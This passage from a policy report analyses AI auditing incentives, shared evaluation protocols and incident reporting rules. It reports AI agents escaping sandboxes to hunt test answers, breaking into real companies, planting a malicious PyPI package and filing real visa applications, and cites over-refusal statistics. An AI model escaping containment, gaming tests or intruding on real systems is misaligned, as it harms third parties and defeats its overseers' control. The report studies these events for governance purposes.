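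So far, buyers and insurers seem to ask mostly about their own losses. The ElevenLabs policy covers financial loss from false statements, leaked data and unauthorized advice. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the new joint certification as a review of business risk. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, over 100 security executives from large companies advised on AIUC-1. Their job is to protect their own employers. KPMG Canada says that boards and regulators increasingly ask how a company governs its AI and who is accountable. A developer could answer those questions well without testing whether its model can help make a weapon.

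The insurance market has grown beyond AIUC. Agent Insured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* (2026) lists products for businesses of every size, from insurers including Munich Re and HSB. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that insurance will be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI. The risks of developing frontier models are much harder to price. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether.

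Some of what buyers want does bear on severe risks. An agent that resists hidden malicious instructions is harder for a criminal to take over. Good security can also stop a thief from copying a model and running it without safeguards. But a developer might protect the service its customers use and neglect the computers where it trains new models. Thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier developers. An auditor who examined only the service customers use could find no problems and miss the more dangerous weakness.

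Insurers could put pressure on frontier developers indirectly. If they charged a business lower premiums for building on an audited model, the business would have a reason to prefer that model, and the developer would have a reason to get the audit. This could work well for failures that cost the business money, but for a catastrophe that mainly hurt third parties, it would work only if courts were likely to make the business or the developer pay.

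Governments are the customers most likely to care about severe risks, because they are responsible for public safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defense. Even then, some developers would lose little by refusing an audit. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, doesn't prioritize selling to companies.

### The danger of choosing an easy auditor

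Even if customers did want evidence about severe risks, a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor could look for a lenient one, and customers may see only the certificate. Suppose, as in the previous section, that an empty audit costs 2 and teaches the developer nothing, and that customers pay 6 for any certificate. With no other members, a developer gets 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 from a real audit and 6 − 2 = 4 from an empty one.

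Stronger demand for certificates doesn't help. If customers paid 20, the developer would get 14 from the real audit and 18 from the empty one, still a difference of 4. The real audit becomes the better choice only if customers will pay over 4 more for it, which they can't do unless they can tell the two apart.

Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. *Frontier AI Auditing* blames the failures at Enron and Wirecard partly on auditors that earned most of their money from a few large clients. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there are barely more than seven frontier developers.

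AIUC has a more unusual conflict of interest. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited firms such as Schellman gather the audit evidence. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an early investor in AIUC, according to *AIUC*, a company profile updated in April 2026. His investment would matter more if AIUC began to certify Anthropic's products.

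AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive failures. This is a better safeguard than most auditors can offer, if AIUC itself bears much of the loss. If other insurers bear most of it, AIUC still earns more by certifying more agents but loses less when one fails. In either case, the incentive applies only to harms that the policy covers.

The simplest remedies are rules for the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company they have audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for easy terms. An independent body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American oversight board has done for the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal.

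Another remedy is to have someone else pay the auditor. An insurer has a reason to hire a strict auditor because it wants to know the true risk, but it cares mainly about the losses it covers. Business customers could pay, though they too would care most about their own losses. Regulators could choose auditors and pay them from a common fund, which fits severe risks better. An industry levy could also pay for audits, but a voluntary levy would bring back free riding. The paper doesn't recommend one method because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

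Most of the stronger remedies need a government. The oversight body would need legal authority to punish bad auditors, and a compulsory levy would need a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private firms do the audits under public supervision. Mueller and Yoo would also give the government a backup role, enforcing companies' commitments and stepping in if private standards fail. Customers and insurers might give developers a reason to get audits, but they couldn't be sure on their own that the audits were good.

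### Evidence that outside demand is enough

A growing number of ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificates would show that customers can spread an AI standard, but it would be little evidence about severe risks. Purchase contracts would be more useful evidence. Large buyers would be rewarding work on severe risks if they began to ask for the results of tests on weapons or model theft and turned away developers that had none.

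Insurance prices would help too if insurers charged less to cover an agent built on a model with a level 2 audit. The discount would have to be large enough to affect which model a business chose.

If a developer paid for a level 2 audit before any law required it and before its rivals had one, that would be good evidence against the need for a critical mass. A White House deadline for hiring auditors will make such cases harder to find, because a developer that hires one now may be responding to the government. The $1 million fee probably doesn't deter developers, since it is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They may worry more about delays, leaked secrets or an embarrassing result.

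The most persuasive evidence for this view would be a developer that lost a major customer over a bad audit of a severe risk, fixed the problem and won the customer back. If developers with bad audits or no audits kept selling as much as before, customers would not be providing the reward this view depends on.

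## The view that common tests would come too early, tested on evaluation protocols

An auditor's verdict on a model means more if other developers' models have taken the same tests. A shared evaluation protocol would make that possible, but some people think it is too early for one because testing methods are still so poor that it is healthy for developers to converge slowly. Others fear that the largest developers would write the protocol to suit themselves. It could shut out smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

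If either objection is right, developers are staying out of a common protocol for some reason other than its lack of members. Some would keep their own tests even if every rival had joined, and others might want to join but be unable to.

### The case for waiting

In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, asked for comments on a draft guide to automated tests and wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge." In another draft, NIST argued that people use AI in so many ways that organizations need to customize their tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants testing methods to improve alongside work on longer-term standards.

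A poor test can do more harm once everyone uses it. Developers will train their models to do well on whatever it measures, and a better test will be harder to introduce because its scores can't be compared with the old test's scores. Similarly, Bell designed the Picturephone to show faces before it knew that a customer like Alcoa would want to use it for text.

Waiting also leaves the public without an easy way to tell which models are safer. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports growing agreement that governments and experts must promptly correct the shortcomings of today's tests. But someone could reasonably want better testing methods now and a fixed set of tests later.

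### What two results need to have in common

Ten governments and the institutes that test AI for them have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to work on shared methods. Its members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network's first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers. Two safety results are comparable only if the testers handled six things in the same way.

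| What must match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Task set | One tester asks all 200 questions and another asks the easiest 100 |
| Tools and attempts | One model can search the web and try ten times, while another gets one try without the web |
| Effort to draw out ability | One tester spends a month improving the instructions and another uses a first draft |
| Safeguards | One model refuses dangerous questions and another has its refusals switched off |
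| Scoring | One grader accepts a partly correct answer and another doesn't |
| Reporting | One tester publishes the average score and another publishes only the best |

The number of attempts alone can change a model's score greatly. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving any task each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report about 20%. A tester who allows ten, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, will report about 89%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

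Testers' effort is harder to standardize. Too little can make a model look less capable than it is. But if testers improve their instructions on the same questions they use for the final score, the score may overstate what the model can do because the instructions happen to suit those questions. *Best Practice* therefore recommends using a separate set of questions for each step.

The network thinks scoring should always be the same but instructions and settings sometimes need to differ, because wording that suits one model may confuse another. A protocol could give every model identical instructions, or give testers equal time to find the best instructions for each. Identical instructions are easier to check, but equal time is probably better when testing for dangerous abilities, since a criminal would also keep trying until something worked.

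### One model with three scores

The network's first exercise, in late 2024, shows how much these choices matter. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), had American, British and Singaporean institutes test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. One test, SQuAD2.0, measures whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognize when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

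| Institute | Instructions | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic | None | No | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic | Four | No | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed | None | Yes | 82.7 |

The institutes had deliberately used different instructions to see how much the results would change, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs, so none of these scores was a mistake.

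The three institutes also gave the model GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and this time Singapore's first score was wrong. It was 89.9%, more than six points below the American score, although both institutes had used the same eight worked examples. When the institutes compared their code and the model's answers, they found that their software allowed different answer lengths and picked out the final number differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

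Larger gaps occur when testers don't coordinate their methods. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older Meta model that scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because testers used different software.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from each other

In a 2025 joint evaluation, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the other could run its tests.

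Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models. Because Anthropic published that finding, it probably wasn't trying only to embarrass its rival.

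OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in tests designed to catch false statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. To set a pass mark for such tests, developers would have to agree on how many refusals are as bad as one false answer.

Another test used 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways. An automated grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that most of the difference came from errors by the grader, which often counted a polite change of subject as a failure. If the companies had already made this grader part of a common standard, it would have kept underrating Claude until someone changed the standard. This is good evidence for waiting, at least with automated graders.

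OpenAI wasn't aiming for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, though it thought more standardization would make such exercises easier. It valued Anthropic's tests because some covered situations that its own did not, such as whistleblowing. Identical tests would have given the two companies a better comparison but might have missed some faults. A common protocol would therefore work best as a small core that developers add their own tests to.

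### Tests of AI agents are less settled

The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. *UK AISI's International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that participants gave agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Two other AI models judged the agents' behavior. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and they were usually more lenient. A pass mark that relied on these judges could let through behavior that a person would have called unsafe.

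In the other half of the exercise, institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two models on hacking tasks. They began with the same settings and then changed them one at a time. One model did worse when its output was more random, while the other's results hardly changed, so a common setting could favor one model over another. The models also ran into software faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have reflected a broken test rather than a lack of ability.

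These results are a reason to wait before standardizing tests for agents, but they don't justify institutes working separately, because the institutes found the problems by starting from common settings and studying the results together.

By February 2026 the network's members had agreed on eight general principles, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting how uncertain the result is. They had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be, according to *UK AISI's International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The guidance they finished in July doesn't cover how to test agents and safeguards or how to interpret results. They will turn to testing agents next, according to *UK AISI's International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

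In less than two years, the institutes went from comparing three sets of scores to agreeing on methods for the simplest kind of test. They still have no common set of safety tests or pass marks. That is slow compared with AI development, but people who worry about fixing tests too early should be fairly happy that agreement on methods came first.

### Comparing models before rivals join

A common protocol is more likely to need a critical mass if most of its value comes from comparing models. In the ten-developer example, a developer gains 4 from its own tests and another 1 for each rival that adopts the protocol. But it can often make the comparison without the rival's help. OpenAI, for example, tested the Claude models through a connection that customers could also use. A Picturephone owner couldn't see someone who had only an ordinary telephone, but a developer can give the common test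 to any model its rivals have released.

Suppose a developer can get half the benefit of comparison this way, or 0.5 for each of its nine rivals. Adopting the protocol alone is then worth 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, ignoring the cost of the extra tests. That is 1.5 less than the cost of 10. Each rival that joins adds the other 0.5, so the developer needs three partners to break even instead of six.

The other half depends on cooperation, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and they may also need the developer to switch off safeguards. The developer can later withdraw permission. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the joint evaluation, in a dispute over terms of use, according to *Briefly's Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

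Even a few partners can be very useful. Singapore needed only two to discover that its mathematics score was wrong, and the correction would have been valuable even if no other institute had run the test. A government institute can also test a released model and publish the score whether or not the developer has joined, which makes it harder for developers to hide a bad result by staying out.

Testing clearly has stand-alone value, but it is less clear that a developer gains much by using common tests instead of its own. Common tests save it the work of writing tests, and customers may trust them more because the developer didn't design them, but its own tests may suit its models better. The value of common tests probably does come mostly from comparing results, though a developer can get much of that value with a few partners or none.

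### Agreeing on how to report results

Developers could agree on how to record test results without agreeing on which tests to run. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for these records, launched in February 2026. Each record shows who ran the test, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to read the score. It can also include the model's individual answers.

By May 4, 2026, Batzner and colleagues had converted more than 200,000 results from 31 formats for the project's database, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* later put the total at about 230,000 and estimated that reproducing the results would cost up to $370,000. A researcher can save some of that money by reusing the results, even if no frontier developer submits a record.

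These figures measure how much data the project has collected, not how many developers have adopted the format. Many results came from public rankings and papers, which contributors can convert without the developer's involvement. In this respect, a reporting format is much easier to start than a video telephone network. But conversion can't recover details that were never recorded. Only about 2% of the results identify the service or software that ran the model, which can affect its score. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format's value depends on broad adoption, and developers' participation would help most in supplying these missing details.

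The format can expose disagreements but can't settle them. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests and compared the results with the official records. On one test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched. On another, they couldn't compare the scores because a change in the order of the data had caused the software to select different examples.

Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are shared software for running tests, and both come with many public tests and record the results automatically. The institutes used both in their 2024 exercise, and Every Eval Ever can convert Inspect's records. Interest extends beyond AI companies. Drupal, a project that makes software for building websites, plans to use Every Eval Ever's format and match its own tests to Inspect's structure.

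A split between reporting formats does fairly little harm. OpenEval stores more than 8 million model responses in its own format, and the website Hugging Face began collecting test scores in the same month that Every Eval Ever launched, but software can copy a record from one system to another if it contains the necessary details. Software can't turn a score on a chemistry test into a score on a hacking test, so agreeing on a format commits developers to much less than agreeing on tests.

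### Pass marks and tests that become too easy

A pass mark is the hardest part of a protocol to get right. If SQuAD2.0 measured a dangerous ability, and a developer could release a model only if it scored below 80, Llama 3.1 would have passed in Britain and Singapore but failed in the United States. A developer that wanted to pass could make less effort to draw out the model's ability.

Tests also go out of date quickly. Researchers published GSM8K in 2021, and by late 2024 Llama solved about 96% of its problems. The institutes acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning the best models scored too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for refusing to reveal a hidden password. OpenAI keeps making its tests harder for this reason.

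A saturated safety test is too easy to pass, but when a test of dangerous ability saturates, nearly every new model exceeds the limit and the score no longer shows which is most dangerous. Regulators would then have to block all of those models, find another test or ignore the limit.

Developers could agree in advance on when to retire a test and who will choose the next one. They could also run the old and new tests side by side for a few months, so people can still follow progress across the change. These arrangements would reduce the risk of locking in a bad test, but they would give whoever chose the replacements a lot of power.

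### Who might be shut out

In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework, which the American government didn't plan to publish, that let the government review their models for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would turn to "government-approved" closed models. The framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, and some companies that worked with them didn't know whether they could submit one. Such a company might be willing to pay to take part, but more members wouldn't help unless the rules let it in.

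Some people thought the omission could help open-weight developers by sparing them the review. Whether it helps or hurts probably depends on how much customers care about government approval.

The White House had also considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry. In September, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relayed a report by The Information that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both men had questioned new AI regulation. The article separately reports the exclusion argument, the worry that an industry body then being planned could keep open-model developers from helping to write its standards, but doesn't attribute it to either man. Meta and Nvidia were at the August meeting where companies accepted the voluntary framework, so they evidently didn't object to every form of government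 testing.

The tests don't have to disadvantage open-weight models. All the institutes in the 2024 exercise could test Llama because it was open. But a test with safeguards switched on may favor closed models, because a developer can put a filter between a closed model and its users but can't force people to use that filter with a downloaded copy. That advantage partly reflects a real difference in risk, and a protocol could report scores with and without safeguards so that buyers can see where the protection comes from.

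Cost could also keep small developers out. A $500,000 set of tests would take 0.05% of a $1 billion budget but 10% of a $5 million one. France's AI institute recommends starting with light tests and going further only if the results suggest a problem, which would help. The network hasn't settled whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

Interest in comparable tests extends beyond the largest American companies. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. The contributors weren't speaking for their companies, so their participation doesn't show that Chinese developers would accept a protocol written in Washington.

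The complaint about secrecy should be the easiest to deal with. Testers have good reason to keep some questions private, because a developer could train its model on the answers and a criminal could learn from dangerous material. UK AISI notes that Canada's AI institute recommends withholding such details while being open about a test's purpose and method. The American government could do the same by publishing which models its framework covers, who may submit one and what happens after a bad result. A small developer would then know whether it could take part and what to prepare for, without seeing the questions.

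## Whether incident reporting depends on how many developers take part

Incident reporting may depend on other developers for information even more than a shared evaluation protocol does. Anyone can test a released model, but often only its developer knows that it broke into another company's computers during a private test. However, a developer can read its rivals' public reports without filing any, and a company that files one bears most of the burden.

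Several AI developers had incidents to report in 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had hacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the attack. They had escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and searched for the answers to a test they were taking. Break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google became public over the next two months.

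### What a common format has to settle

Suppose a model reaches the open internet during a test, tries a common password on a real company's server and fails to get in. One developer might record an incident, another a near miss, and a third nothing. A shared format needs a rule for classifying such cases. It also needs a severity scale, so that a failed guess doesn't count the same as a stolen database.

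The format should identify the model, whether the public can use it, and which safeguards were on. It should set a reporting deadline and specify whether that runs from the incident or from when the developer finds out. It also has to specify who receives the report and how much of it they may publish.

Existing laws require little of this information. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires an incident report to include four things, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to list the model's name, the severity or the safeguards separately. A developer may well include these in its statement, but it doesn't have to.

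Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that someone investigating the Hugging Face attack would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. Without these answers, it's hard to tell whether the attack was a sign of dangerous new abilities or of a badly built sandbox.

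### Anthropic's break-ins under two sets of rules

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told there was no internet connection, but there was one, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models got into the systems of three real organizations.

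Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

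Anthropic began its search on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it began trying to notify the victims, but it had reached only two of them when it published its account on July 30.

SB 53 probably didn't require a report on the break-ins. If it had, the report would have been due by August 8, 15 days after the discovery. Arnold and Llerena explain that the law recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident." Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins caused no known injuries, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did.

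The European Union's AI Act might have treated the same events differently, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Act's definition arguably leaves out a hack that causes no death, injury, violation of fundamental rights, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. However, the European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. Neither that guidance nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is binding. The July 2025 version of the code gives developers that sign it five days to report a serious breach. If the Mythos 5 break-in counted as one, Anthropic should have reported it to the AI Office by July 29, the day before it told the public.

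In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which dated from January. Its first search had missed the records, and staff found them in August while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer can report a seven-month-old incident on time. A rule like this gives developers some reason not to search their records, since the 15 days never start if they don't.

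Anthropic had also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' alignment. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. A fast report can therefore be wrong about the cause, which is one of the points that matter most to other developers. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, and the EU code calls for follow-up reports, including one after the developer has resolved the incident.

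### Where the rules conflict

The table compares the main schemes as of December 2026.

| Scheme | What to report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Specified kinds of actual harm, or deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or a suitable public safety agency in the 24-hour cases |
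| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from early 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| OECD framework (voluntary) | Events that caused harm, or plausibly could have | None | Whoever runs the scheme |
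| Super Intelligence Force's request | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Federal officials |

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an incident if it causes harm and a hazard if it plausibly could. The failed password guess could be a hazard under its 2025 framework, but it wouldn't be reportable in California. The framework has 29 items to fill in, seven of them mandatory, so a California report wouldn't contain enough information to complete it. The states agree on what to report but not on how quickly. If the New York law had applied to the July break-ins, Anthropic would have had until July 27 to report them.

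The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, made the broadest demand on October 9. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice form, but the form didn't load and the model found the real one. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

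The task force said immediate disclosure was "not optional," according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force's statement named no penalty and didn't define an incident. The visa applications would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold, but they were reportable under the federal demand. By that standard, Anthropic had arguably waited too long, because it had known about the incidents since late September.

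The task force then asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting process that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to settle the government's approach to AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. SB 53 lets California accept a federal standard, even one issued as a guidance document, in place of its own reporting rules if the standard is at least as strict. Michael's process could therefore become a common format for the federal government and California without a new act of Congress.

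### Who gains from a report

Reports from several developers can reveal a pattern that no single developer would notice. Suppose ten developers buy tests from the same supplier, and a fault in the tests has a one-in-five chance of causing an incident at each developer in a given year. If an analyst needs reports from two developers to suspect the supplier, the chance of getting them that year is about 10% if three developers report their incidents, 26% if five do, and 62% if all ten do.

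Finding patterns across developers' reports is the benefit most like the Picturephone's, because it grows as more developers take part. But when reports are public, even a developer that never files one can use the findings. Some patterns also show up in a single company's reports. For example, all four break-ins that Anthropic reported happened in tests built by the same partner.

Reports can also warn other developers, and a single one may be enough. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found break-ins that the two victims it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed. It didn't need to have filed a report itself to benefit from the disclosure. Anthropic then urged other developers to do similar searches.

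A developer can learn from its own incidents without other developers taking part. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that Anthropic built after the July incidents to detect when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But Anthropic learned from searching its records and investigating what it found, and it could have done both without telling anyone. Publishing may add some insight. For example, Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 break-in so that outside researchers could build on its analysis.

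The burdens of reporting fall mostly on the developer that reports. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. California's attorney general is also investigating. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The legal risk may be smaller than developers fear, at least under the main federal hacking law. That law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, a requirement that is hard to apply when a model acts by itself.

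Some companies have disclosed incidents slowly. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack sooner, but the victim had already made it public. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence that a developer will sometimes report an incident when it could have stayed quiet, although Anthropic had to tell the victims, and one of them might have gone public.

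### How many reports developers have filed

Nobody outside the agencies seems to know how many reports developers have filed under these rules. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from January 1, 2027, but these will be anonymized and combine many incidents, so they may not show which developer reported what.

At a hearing in August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If the first summary shows no reports, that could mean developers ignored the law or no incident met the threshold. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once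 fought*.

Many more events could qualify under a broader definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which a model did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, according to sources quoted in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no break-ins as serious as the four it had disclosed. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tens of thousands of cases include failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behavior, and most had caused no known harm in the real world.

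The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. Under California's threshold, an agency may receive almost none, but if every failed escape counted, it could receive more than its staff could read. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine some events into periodic reports. A developer could then describe each break-in separately but give only a total for failed password guesses.

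Even the best-documented incident has large gaps in its public record. METR and another research group investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity more than a month before that period began. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A rival could learn a lot from their report about how the agents behaved, but much less about why OpenAI didn't stop them.

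### Confidentiality, legal protection and members-only access

Confidentiality makes a report less embarrassing. SB 53 exempts reports from California's public records law, though officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. But a confidential report may not warn anyone else in time. If OpenAI had told only California about the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic might have had to wait for an annual summary that didn't name OpenAI and perhaps left out the details Anthropic needed. The EU's rules have a similar weakness, because they don't require developers to share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry.

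Legal protection reduces a different deterrent to reporting. GovAI recommends testing safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. In November, the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). But this flexibility seems intended for the victims of AI-driven attacks rather than for developers whose models carry them out.

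Developers may find little political support for protection from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused to let the government shield them from it, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses those models. That could make AI companies more careful, but it would also make honest reports riskier to file. A broad safe harbor, however, could prevent victims from recovering their losses. A narrower one could stop regulators from fining a company over what it voluntarily reported, while still letting victims sue.

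Members-only access gives developers something in return for their reports. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Each member's money would be at risk when another had an accident, so members would have good reason to study one another's failures. But the lessons might not reach outsiders whose systems were in danger. PyPI's staff, for example, needed to know about the malicious package but wouldn't belong to an insurer for AI developers.

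### When reporting is worthwhile

In the ten-developer example, suppose 3 of the cost of 10 comes from investigating incidents and 7 from the harm a developer suffers by reporting them. The developer learns lessons worth 4 from investigating, so it will investigate whether or not it reports. The table shows how much better off it is if it reports than if it keeps quiet, assuming that each other developer's reports are worth 1 to anyone who can read them. In the last column, confidentiality and legal protection reduce the harm from 7 to 3.

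| Other developers reporting | Public reports | Members-only reports | Members-only reports with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −7 | −3 |
| 3 | −7 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | −7 | −1 | 3 |
| 9 | −7 | 2 | 6 |

When reports are public, each developer does better by free riding, reading its rivals' reports without publishing its own, no matter how many others report. When only members can read the reports, developers face a coordination problem much like the Picturephone's. Reporting then becomes worthwhile for a developer if seven others also report, or three if it has protection.

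In practice, public reporting may also depend on how many developers take part, because a break-in looks less damaging when rivals have just admitted to their own. If each rival's disclosure reduced the harm by 1, the figures for public reports would match those for members-only reports without protection. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 fits this idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that other developers learned where to look from OpenAI's report.

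The main problem with incident reporting as it works now is therefore free-riding. Its most valuable result so far was a public warning that rivals could use without reporting anything themselves.

A law could give developers a reason to report if the penalty for not reporting exceeded 7 for public reports, or 3 if protection reduced the harm by as much as in the table. Developers might still expect to avoid the penalty by staying silent, because they hold the records. GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must keep, which would at least give an investigator records to check.

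Michael could also design the federal process to protect developers that report incidents while still warning everyone else. Developers could send the government a full report in confidence, and officials could publish the technical lesson within days without naming the company. Because there are so few frontier developers, people would sometimes guess which one had filed the report. But another developer that had connected its tests to the internet by mistake would know to check them.

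## How earlier shared systems won or lost their users

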